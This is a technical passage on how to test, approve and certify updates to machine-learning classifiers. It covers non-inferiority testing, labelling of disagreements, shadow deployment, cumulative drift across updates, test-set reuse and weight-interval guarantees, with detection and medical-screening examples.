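If the team instead requires the update to pass a non-inferiority test in every group, they don't need to correct for multiple tests to avoid wrongly approving a harmful update, because one bad group is enough to block it. But a harmless update with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many cases in every group.

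No formula decides which groups to check. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a vehicle's operating conditions into situations and count evidence separately for each, because a single overall failure rate can hide poor performance in, for example, heavy rain. Three yes-or-no conditions (rain, strong wind, darkness) give eight situations, but ten conditions would give 1,024, most with almost no data. A team can realistically set strict limits for a handful of groups where it has reason to expect trouble. It can search the other groups for unexpected results and then test those on new data.

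### What to put in the test

Targets, look-alikes and past failures should each have their own test set and limit. A plan for a gun detector might look like this.

| Set | Contents | Limit | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Replica guns in varied scenes | Sensitivity at most 1 point lower | 4,700 if 6% flip |
| Look-alikes | Umbrellas, phones, tools, crisp packets | False alarms below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 with no error |
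| Past failures | Cases that earlier updates corrected | At least 95% still right | All that exist |
| Cases that must never fail | A gun held in plain view, close to the camera | No errors | A few dozen |

Pooling the test sets would let gains in one offset losses in another. Past failures get their own set because, in Zhang's vision-language experiment, the newest corrections were the most likely to be lost. Developers will usually have trained on some of these past failures, so they should hold others out for testing.

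A single failure in the last set, such as missing a gun in plain view, should stop a release whatever the average results are. Forty passes in that set provide very little evidence about the overall error rate. The set has to stay small and easy, because if it had 1,000 cases, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in any retraining, 63% of updates would fail it.

Software can enforce such limits automatically. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that accepts or rejects each new model according to written conditions on its accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of answers that changed. One of the most popular conditions among its users requires both a gain in accuracy and few changed answers. The system only handles accuracy, so a developer who wanted separate limits for targets and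 look-alikes would have to run it on each set.

A fixed suite like this only checks for failures somebody has already thought of. An update that makes the classifier miss guns carried in a sling will pass if no test picture shows a sling. Developers also tend to fit their models to a suite they use repeatedly.

Fresh random samples from actual use can reveal the other failures. If one input in 1,000 is of some unforeseen kind, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. It could still go unnoticed, because at a negative flip rate of 3% it would be one of about 90 lost answers, and somebody would have to look through them for a pattern. A random sample may also contain hardly any rare targets, so fresh samples can supplement the fixed sets but not replace them.

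Renggli and colleagues calculate that measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, requires more than 46,000 labels by the simplest method. At two seconds per label, two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 everyday examples in a day, but a label for a tumour may require a biopsy or years of follow-up.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Developers comparing two versions can skip much of that labelling, because cases on which both versions give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the worked example, labelling only the 800 to 1,300 cases whose answers changed gives the same 2.0 points as labelling all 10,000. If that is still too many, developers can label a random half of them and count each one twice. Renggli and colleagues show that when the versions differ on 10% of cases, 2,188 labels are enough to measure the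 change in accuracy to within a point at the same 99.99% reliability. At five seconds per label, this takes about three hours.

Sometimes no labels are necessary. If the old and new versions disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one point, whatever the right answers are. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, used this fact to design a procedure that first measures disagreement on unlabelled inputs and uses labels only if the rate is too high. With a margin of one point, it cleared 56% of harmless updates without labels. Harmless updates with more disagreement took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every input was labelled.

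The 56% is probably optimistic for image classifiers retrained in full. Most of Balachandran's updates changed only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, and simply retraining that classifier typically changed almost no answers. The two ResNet-152 copies that Yan and colleagues compared disagreed on 10.4% of photographs, which is far too many to rule out harm without labels.

Comparing two versions' outputs without labels is even less informative when targets are rare. If cancers make up 0.6% of examinations, two versions that disagree on 0.6% of examinations could differ on every cancer. Without labels, we could guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point of sensitivity only if the versions disagreed on no more than about one examination in 16,000.

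The disagreements alone also can't show how often either version is wrong, because labellers never see the mistakes that both versions make. Suppose the worked example has only two classes, so the versions disagree on the 800 flips and agree on the other 9,200 answers. Accuracy rose from 95% to 97% if those 9,200 are all right, but from 3% to 5% if they are all wrong. The labels on the disagreements would be the same in both cases.

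Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, ran into this with a classifier at the medical device company Medtronic. It checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. To get the new version's specificity, the researchers added the measured improvement to the old version's specificity from an earlier study:

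72.7% + 14.8 points = 87.5%.

The researchers then had experts label every recording in a second set, from different patients. The new version's specificity on this set was 88.9%, close to the earlier estimate, but the old version's was 81.4%, well above the assumed 72.7%, so the improvement was only 7.5 percentage points. If the first calculation had started from 81.4%, the same 307 labels would have produced an estimate of 96.2% for the new version. The two sets of patients may have differed, or the first calculation may have assumed the wrong number of healthy recordings, since experts had not labelled enough recordings to count the healthy ones.

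Labelling a modest random sample of the cases where the two versions agree fixes most of this. In the worked example, developers who labelled 400 of the 9,200 agreed cases would find that about 5% are wrong, plus or minus two percentage points. Labelling agreed cases is also the only way this design could uncover a shortcut that both versions share.

### Running the new version silently

The most realistic source of test cases is the stream of inputs that the old version is already handling. In silent parallel running, also called shadow mode, the new version processes every input too, but nobody acts on its answers. The test then includes the current cameras, patients and weather, and finding where the two versions disagree requires only extra computing. Shadow mode can't show how people will react to the new answers, since they never see them.

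Test cases for rare targets still accumulate slowly. Google's silent mammography trial in London, for example, included only 73 cancers found at screening. By the rule of three, an update that kept the old version's correct answer on all 73 could still lose up to 4% of cancers.

People also tend to check the results every day and stop when they like them, which makes an ordinary significance test invalid. Balachandran uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. In trials that replayed stored data, the procedure caught 651 of 660 updates that had lowered accuracy by at least two points, each within 5,000 inputs, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. It did less well when the mix of inputs changed in sudden bursts, with the 95% intervals missing the true average at some point in 16% of trials. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to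 6.5% of those shorter periods.

The way cases are labelled must not favour either version. Balachandran warns against labelling a case because a user complained about it, since users see and complain about only the old version's answers. Doing biopsies only on growths that the old version reports also biases the comparison, because they can confirm cancers that the new version misses but not additional ones that it finds. A fair comparison needs experts to review both kinds of disagreement, preferably without knowing which version gave which answer.

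## What goes wrong when updates are approved one after another?

A series of updates can make a classifier much worse even if each one passes a fair test against its predecessor, because the small losses each test permits add up. Statisticians call this drift bio-creep. The test also becomes less trustworthy when developers reuse the same cases to judge version after version, because they gradually fit the classifier to those cases.

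### Small losses that add up

The term bio-creep comes from drug trials. A new drug may only need to be nearly as good as the last approved one, which may itself have been only nearly as good as the one before. Companies can change software far more often than drugs, so in 2019 Feng and colleagues simulated the same problem for medical classifiers.

They used a margin of five percentage points, so an update could lose up to that much sensitivity or specificity if it gained on the other measure. In the simulation, each proposed version loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the next version does the reverse. If a company installs every update, the changes add up like this:

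| Updates installed | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Every update satisfies the rule, so none of these approvals is a statistical error. A bigger test set would speed up the decline, because it makes it easier to show that each small loss is within the margin. After the 20 updates, a screening programme with 1,000 cancers a year would miss 125 more of them each year.

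The simulation was meant to provoke drift, and real updates wouldn't alternate so neatly. But a developer might well accept a small loss for a version that is cheaper to run or needs fewer measurements. Companies can also have financial reasons to keep changing a product, since this makes it hard for competitors to compare their own products with it.

### Approval policies and the error budget

The simplest policies are to approve everything, to compare each proposal with the last approved version, or to compare it with the first. Feng and colleagues also designed two stricter policies, which require a proposal to be acceptable against every version approved so far and limit the total number of mistakes. The limit works like a budget:

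1. The company sets the budget, which in the simulations was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any stretch of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one.
2. Each new proposal gets a share of the budget, which caps the chance of approving it if it is bad. If 15 proposals split the budget equally, each gets about 0.013.
3. The policy tests the proposal against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the whole share, because a bad proposal can't get through without passing the first comparison that it should fail.
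4. If there are too few cases to decide, the policy waits for more and tests again, for a limited number of rounds. The share has to cover all of these attempts.
5. When a proposal is more than 15 rounds old, its share returns to the budget.

The second strict policy adds a way to increase the budget. Whenever an approved version turns out to be no worse than the last benchmark on either measure and better on at least one, it becomes the new benchmark and the budget grows by another 0.2.

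The table gives the sensitivity under each policy in three simulations. Specificity was always within half a point of it.

| Policy | Proposals that decline as above: final | Proposals that improve, then alternately decline and improve: final | Proposals with large gains: average over the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
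| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Error budget with rewards | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, the policy that compared each proposal with the most recently approved version approved about nine updates, and the classifier lost about seven points on both measures. The loss would have been larger if the tests had been better at recognising acceptable updates, since there were nearly 200 proposals. The policies that compared proposals with earlier versions approved about one update each. This matches the arithmetic, because a second update leaves the classifier worse than the original on both measures.

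Comparing only with the first version has a different weakness, which showed up in the second simulation. The original classifier had a sensitivity of 69.7%, so this policy would allow a version at 80% to be replaced by one at 75%. Comparing with the last version worked well here, probably because these proposals failed the test by getting worse on both measures. If a proposal has to be acceptable against every earlier version, it can't fall more than five points below the best of them on either measure unless a test gives the wrong result.

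The strict policies are slower to approve good updates. When every proposal brought a large gain, their average sensitivity over the run was about two points lower than with the simpler comparisons and up to four points lower than with approving everything. (The paper's text reports a 4% difference between the final versions, but its results table shows almost none.) The delay lowered average sensitivity more when the developer kept retraining on a growing collection of data. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%, but the average over the whole run was 82.5% with the error budget and 92.2% with approving everything, so patients would have spent longer with a worse classifier under the error budget.

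Because the budget renews itself, it also doesn't guarantee a lifetime limit on bad approvals. Over 200 rounds, it allows an expected 2.7. Without renewal, the budget would eventually be too small for any update to be approved. Feng and colleagues suggest using an automatic policy for routine updates and having experts do a full review every couple of years.

### When the population changes

These guarantees assume that the classifier keeps seeing the same kinds of patients through the same equipment. Feng and colleagues also tested cases where this assumption fails. When all versions got better and worse together, the error budget still worked, because the versions' ranking stayed the same. When different versions were better at different times, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 69% with the policy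 and 71% without updates.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposed running several approval policies at once and learning which to trust. After each batch of labelled cases, the method multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how badly the policy's chosen classifier performed. With λ = 1.6, a policy whose loss is consistently 0.2 higher than another's has only 4% of the other's weight after ten batches. The system can also decline to answer, for instance by passing the case to a doctor, but this incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes only a limited amount between batches, the average loss can't exceed that penalty by more than a chosen margin. The simulations used a loose margin of 60%, which allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the penalty.

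Feng simulated four patterns, including a population that shifted just after each approval and a stable one where most updates were harmful. No fixed policy was best in all four, but in each pattern the learning method with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies tested. The method was slightly too cautious when used to predict deaths in hospital from ten years of intensive-care records. Its average loss was about 0.08, compared with 0.075 for blindly approving each quarterly update.

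This approach needs correct answers for every batch soon after the classifier processes it. That is realistic for deaths in intensive care but not for missed cancers.

### How a test set wears out

Suppose developers train 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and test them on the same 1,000 cases. Chance typically moves each score by about one point. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 91.8%, although the winner is no better than the rest. A fresh test of the winner would show about 90%. If the versions make similar mistakes, the best score will average closer to 90%.

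Scores can rise much further when developers use each result to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test set with two classes. Without learning anything about the images, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept is slightly better than 50% by luck, and the vote combines these small gains into a larger one. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 test cases, the combined answers score about 57%, but they are no better than guessing on new cases. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of cases.

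Honest developers can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave each case 10,000 random measurements and a random label. A simulated analyst picked the 500 measurements that seemed most related to the label, after checking that each relationship also held on the test set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that test set, although no classifier could be expected to score better than 50% on new data.

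Hiding the scores and answering only "approved" or "rejected" doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who made 50 attempts to modify a classifier that was already the best possible. Each attempt faced an ordinary significance test at the 10% level on the same 100 cases. In 75% of runs, the test approved at least one inferior version. By the end, the approvals implied that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

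### Making a test set last longer

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's algorithm for reporting scores without revealing much about the test set. Let R be the lowest error rate reported so far and r the new version's error rate on the test set. The algorithm reports

r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if r < R − η;

R again, otherwise.

If the step η is 0.5 points and the best reported error is 8.0%, the Ladder reports 8.0% for a new version with an error of 7.8%, and the developer learns only that it was not clearly better. For a version with an error of 7.3%, it reports 7.5%. Since the reported error can fall only a limited number of times, the developer learns little about individual cases. The worst-case error of the reported score grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, not with its square root. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real entries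 in a contest run by Kaggle, the rankings hardly changed.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout handles more general questions. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the hidden data, the algorithm returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the random-label experiment, the algorithm prevented the false 63% accuracy, although its settings were looser than the proof requires. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that methods based on such noise need test sets too large for many medical uses.

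A yes-or-no policy can also reuse a test set safely if its error budget covers every test that might have taken place. Fifteen rounds have 32,767 possible tests, because each history of approvals and rejections could lead the developer to propose a different version next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, divide an error budget α among these histories. With one candidate per round, the test in round t after p earlier approvals gets

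α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p approvals could have been spread over the earlier rounds. If α is 5%, the first test gets 1.25%. The tenth, after three approvals, gets about one in 3.7 million. On 10,000 cases with 800 flips, the first candidate would need to gain about 0.6 points of accuracy to pass, and the tenth about 1.4.

Sun and colleagues tried this method on a system that repeatedly modified a classifier of forest types, with up to eight candidate changes in each of 200 rounds. Under other approval methods, up to 20.7% of the approved changes were not real improvements. Their method approved no such changes, and the classifier's final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best. However, like McNemar's test, the method does not limit how many previously correct answers can become wrong.

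Reporting separate results for sensitivity, specificity and particular groups reveals more about the test set than reporting a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the Ladder's protection weakens when a test reports several measures and users can weight them as they like. The number of test cases needed can then again grow with the square root of the number of submissions. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker ranked first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials with feedback on several measures, and in 49% with a single score. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. For a safety test, a single yes or no covering all the limits reveals less about the test set than a table of results.

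### Failures copied into the training data

Developers naturally want to train a classifier on the cases it got wrong. But once a missed stop sign is in the training data, recognising it may only show that the network has memorised the picture. Suppose a test suite has 100 past failures and the team adds 40 of them to the training set. The next version gets all 40 right, along with 45 of the other 60. It scores 85% on the whole suite but 75% on the 60 cases left out of training, which are the only ones that still count as evidence.

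The failures that developers hold out for testing have to come from scenes and people that aren't in the training data. Even after developers remove exact copies, neighbouring frames of the same video or other photographs of the same person can leak the answer.

Contamination can also come from outside the team. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 38.2% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models have already trained on the questions. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's network may be unable to find out which pictures it was trained on.

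### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. At first, this seems to show that the classifiers were badly overfitted to the reused test images.

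But if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost the most, and they lost less than early ones. On ImageNet, the results followed

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to the way the new images had been matched to the old ones for difficulty. The matching relied on noisy measurements of how often people agreed with an image's label. After correcting for this, they could not account for only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

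Later evidence has mostly been reassuring as well. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other explanations, including that having many classes makes a test set harder to exploit. A tumour detector with two classes wouldn't have that protection. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning all the competing models on the test set, a common practice.

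These results support using old benchmarks to rank models that differ by several points. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one response to test reuse, which is to make claims only about rankings, not scores. But a ranking can't show whether a detector meets a requirement to find 95% of stop signs. Rankings are also less reliable when models' scores are close. In Recht and colleagues' comparison, the best model on the original ImageNet images, at 82.9%, dropped to third on the new images, and the fourth-best, at 82.5%, moved up to first. Most decisions about updates involve differences of about that size, often measured on far fewer cases.

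### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on bio-creep | Effect on test wear | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh cases for each decision | None, if each version faces only its predecessor | Prevents it | New labels every time |
| A hidden test set with yes-or-no answers | None, for the same reason | Slows it, if an error budget covers all the decisions | Later updates need larger gains to pass |
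| A permanent comparison with the first version | Limits the total loss, but doesn't protect later gains | None, if the cases are reused | The first version must still run |

Testing each update on fresh cases is the best protection against a test set becoming less reliable with reuse, but for targets as rare as cancers, fresh cases can be too expensive to collect. A hidden test set is a reasonable compromise for frequent small updates, provided that the people who hold it don't also train the classifier. It still has to be replaced when the cameras or patients change.

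Once a set of cases has labels, running the first version and the best later version on it takes only computing time. A developer can therefore use them as permanent points of comparison and require each new version to be acceptable against both. This means keeping the old versions, and any software they depend on, in working order.

Comparing an update with the first version is too lenient if the first version no longer works well. In Aberdeen, for example, after the upgrade to the mammography machines, a new version could easily have beaten the unchanged cancer detector and still have been unusable. Each update therefore also has to meet the original requirement on current images.

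## Can it be proved in advance that an update will leave recognition intact?

For small networks, and for updates confined to the last layer of larger ones, developers can prove in advance that an update will keep accuracy above a chosen level. They prove that every model within a region of weights around the old model meets this requirement, so any update that stays inside the region meets it too, whatever data produced the update. Developers then don't need to test each new version, so the test cases don't become less reliable through repeated use, and small losses across updates can't add up to more than the original limit. But the region is often small, and a classifier confined to it may have difficulty learning anything new.

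### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let θ be the old weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A connected set T of weights that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the whole population of old cases. With δ = 0.05, every model in T is at least 95% accurate on them. If the old model is that accurate, the set containing only θ qualifies, but it permits no update at all. The aim is therefore to find a large region.

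This definition doesn't refer to the new training data, so the guarantee for the old cases holds even if the new data are mislabelled or an attacker chose them. The guarantee doesn't cover the new cases.

The safe region, meaning all the weight settings that leave recognition intact, has an irregular shape that nobody can compute for a realistic network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for a box inside it, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Elastic weight consolidation also restricts changes to important weights, but it only penalises them, so training can still move those weights out of the safe region if that improves the fit to the new data enough.

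### Pushing a box through a network

Interval bound propagation checks a box by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Suppose a target has the single input value x = 2. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, w₁x) and h₂ = max(0, w₂x), the second computes the score s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, and the classifier accepts the input if s > 0. The old weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1.

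| Quantity | Old model | Every weight within 0.1 of its old value | Every weight within 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| v₁h₁ | 2 | 1.62 to 2.42 | 1.28 to 2.88 |
| v₂h₂ | −1 | −1.32 to −0.72 | −1.68 to −0.48 |
| Score s | 1 | 0.30 to 1.70 | −0.40 to 2.40 |

Every model in the smaller box accepts the target, but some in the larger box reject it. If every weight can move by up to r, the lowest possible score is 1 − 7r, so the target is always accepted as long as r is below 1/7, or about 0.14.

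With several classes, the method gives the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the right class still scores above the others, every model in the box classifies the case correctly, and the case is certified. The certified accuracy is the share of certified cases. Calculating it takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

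To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues adjust the limits of each weight to increase

size of the box + λ(δ − worst-case error).

The multiplier λ grows whenever the worst-case error exceeds δ, which pushes the box to shrink again. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no slope for the search to follow. The search uses a smooth substitute instead, and the finished box is checked with real accuracy.

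The boxes found early in the search left the most room for learning, although they were not the largest. As the search went on, it widened the limits of weights that hardly affect the output and froze the ones that the next task needed. The researchers therefore saved boxes along the way.

Developers keep an update inside the box by clamping the weights. After each training step, they return any weight that has crossed a limit to that limit. Suppose training on look-alikes changes the weights (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) in the example to (1.05, 0.8, 0.7, −1.05). The target's score would drop to −0.21, so the classifier would reject it. Clamping to the smaller box gives (1.05, 0.6, 0.9, −1.05) and a score of 0.63. If the classifier has learned several tasks in turn, the developers compute a box for each task and keep the weights where all the boxes overlap.

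### From a sample to the population

The requirement concerns all old cases, but developers can only check N of them. For a fixed box, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability 1 − β, the certified accuracy in the population is lower than in the sample by no more than

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a guarantee of 95% requires a certified accuracy of 96.2% on the sample. Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of √(σ²/(Nβ)), where σ² is the variance of the result on a single case. This margin is at most 2.2 points. It would be 1.0 point at 95% accuracy, but the developers don't know the true variance. Both inequalities give wider margins than necessary here. Because each case is either certified or not, developers could use exact binomial limits, as the rule of three does for zero errors, and the margin at 95% accuracy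 would be about 0.4 points.

A single margin is enough for the infinitely many models in the box, because the sample measures one fixed quantity, the share of cases that every model in the box gets right. But this works only if developers fix the box before drawing the sample. The search looks for weights that can change without causing errors on the cases it uses. If those cases include no pedestrian in a wheelchair, a weight that matters only for recognising wheelchair users will seem free to change, and the search will widen that weight's limits. Certifying the box on the same cases would also miss the problem. Developers therefore need one set of cases to train the model, another to choose the box and a third to certify it.

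Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the evaluation cases should be held out during training, but their printed algorithm uses the same data set for training and for the box search. If the experiments followed it, the reported guarantees hold for those data but could be too high for new cases. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead bounds the set of weights that training could have reached if some of the examples had been different, and uses this to limit how much worse the model can do on new cases than on its training data.

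Certifying several saved boxes also widens the statistical margin. The published settings would save 10 boxes per search for one experiment and 100 for another. If developers certify all of them on the same 10,000 fresh cases so that they can use any of them, Hoeffding's margin rises from 1.2 points for one box to 1.6 for 10 and 1.9 for 100. A guarantee on sensitivity based on the 737 screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian mammography comparison would have a margin of 4.5 points even for a single box.

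### What the experiments found

The main predecessor is InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. It starts with a large box and shrinks it until the certified accuracy is high enough. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network was 95.3% accurate on its first task, and InterContiNet guaranteed that later training would not reduce that accuracy below about 90.5%. With the loosest setting, the guaranteed accuracy was under 5%, but the actual accuracy stayed above 90%. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only for the training set.

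They also split two standard image collections into five pairs of classes and trained on one pair after another. The table gives the average accuracy over all five pairs after training on the last one.

| Images and question | Plain training | InterContiNet | Training on all the data at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST): which of two, given the pair | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
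| Digits: first or second in its pair | 64.6% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits: which of ten | 19.0% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10): which of two, given the pair | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| Photographs: first or second in its pair | 69.2% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs: which of ten | 15.6% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet usually beat plain training, but when it had to choose among ten classes, it did far worse than a network trained on all the data at once. The guarantee's main drawback is that the network learns less.

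Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests. On the digits, they used a network with two small convolutional layers and a final layer, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They plot certified and actual accuracies as curves but don't give the values. They report that the new method's guarantees were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's, and that its actual accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. They also found InterContiNet numerically unstable. Its published learning rates range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. For two tasks using the digits, the new method took 43 seconds, InterContiNet took 70, and plain training took 16.

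In a separate experiment on the ten-way digit question, the box left so little room for new learning that the network, after learning one pair of digits, reached an average accuracy of only 20% on the next. The researchers then froze some of the weights before searching for the box, so that the search could concentrate on the rest. Accuracy on the new pair rose to 73% when they used a sample of the upcoming digits to help choose which weights to freeze, but was 39% at best without one. Results varied a lot between runs, but a developer who knows roughly what the network must learn next can evidently leave much more room for it.

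For the photographs, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the first pair of classes, then updated only its final layer. Each text classifier was a single layer on top of a fixed language model. It was trained to detect hate speech in one collection of comments or the sentiment of English reviews, then updated on other collections or other languages. The guarantees for the original task were high enough to be useful, though performance on the new task was sometimes slightly worse.

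The guarantees for the text classifiers cover macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. With two classes, a classifier with 70% sensitivity and 100% specificity would meet a guarantee of 85%. A tumour detector would need separate guarantees for sensitivity and specificity.

### Which answers can still change

The definition of a locally invariant domain limits only average error, so an update inside it could in principle make some right answers wrong while correcting others. Interval bounds provide more protection than the definition requires, because they check each sampled case against every model in the box. If the old model gets 96% of the sampled cases right and 90% are certified, no update in the box can turn more than 6% of the sampled cases into negative flips. Developers also know which sampled cases are certified, so they could reject any box that doesn't certify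 every case that must never fail, such as a gun held in plain view. Cases outside the sample get no individual guarantee.

### Why the boxes are small

Interval bounds do not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose one unit's value lies between 1.8 and 2.2, two units in the next layer copy it, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Later layers start from ranges that are already too wide and widen them further. In a deep network, the search can often meet the requirement only by allowing almost no change to the early layers.

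Updating only a final linear layer avoids most of this. The features it receives are fixed, so the range of each score for a given image can be computed exactly. But such an update can't add new features. If the existing ones don't distinguish a bag of crisps from a gun, no choice of weights in the last layer will.

A failed certificate is weak evidence of harm because the bounds are loose. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested whether language classifiers with standard training resisted synonym swaps. The method certified none of their answers, although the true share that were both correct and resistant could have been anywhere from zero to about 50%.

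Other researchers measure a safe distance from the old weights instead of a box. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) uses the condition

ER + HR²/2 ≤ b,

where R is the distance moved, E limits how fast the old outputs change at the start, H limits how much that rate can grow, and b is the largest acceptable change. With E = 0.1, H = 2 and b = 0.05, the weights can move about 0.18. The hard part is proving a limit on H for a real network.

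The weights can move much further if the test doesn't have to cover every direction. *Flat oceans* (2026) samples random directions from a set chosen to leave the outputs nearly unchanged, and estimates how far the weights can move before more than 10% of those directions change the outputs by over 0.001. These distances were at least 100 times those for unrestricted directions. The method is useful for finding weight changes that could be used for new learning. But up to a tenth of the directions in the set may exceed the 0.001 limit, and training may follow one of them because it doesn't choose its direction at random.

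### Comparing the old and new networks directly

Developers can also attempt a proof after the update, while the old version is still in use. A verifier takes both networks and tries to prove that they give the same answer for every input in a given set. Nobody has to label the inputs or define what counts as a pedestrian, because the old network serves as the specification.

Bounding the two networks separately works badly because, as with the copied unit, even two identical networks would appear to differ. Differential verification instead tracks the difference between them layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that this method gives exactly zero for identical networks. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) used finer approximations of the difference to check compressed networks against their originals.

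Even a small difference between two networks' scores can change the chosen class if two classes are nearly tied. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that deciding whether two networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so no program can do it quickly for every pair of networks unless P = NP. They also found that tracking the difference between the networks doesn't help with this question.

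Restricting the question to inputs on which the old network is confident does help. If the network has a confidence of at least c in one class, that class's score leads every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 for a confidence of 90%. If the verifier proves that no lead can shrink by more than 1.5 anywhere in the input set, the new network must agree wherever the old one was at least 82% confident. On queries restricted in this way, Teuber and colleagues' program solved over four times as many as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks for classifying particle collisions at CERN, the typical speed-up was more than 300-fold.

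These methods suit fine-tuned or compressed networks, whose weights resemble the old ones, and are less useful for a network trained from scratch. As with distillation, developers have to leave out any inputs whose answers the update is meant to correct.

### Reusing an old proof

Exact verifiers often split a problem into cases, such as whether a particular unit is on or off, and prove each case separately. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the splits that worked for the old network as the starting point for checking the new one. This shortens the search without weakening the proof.

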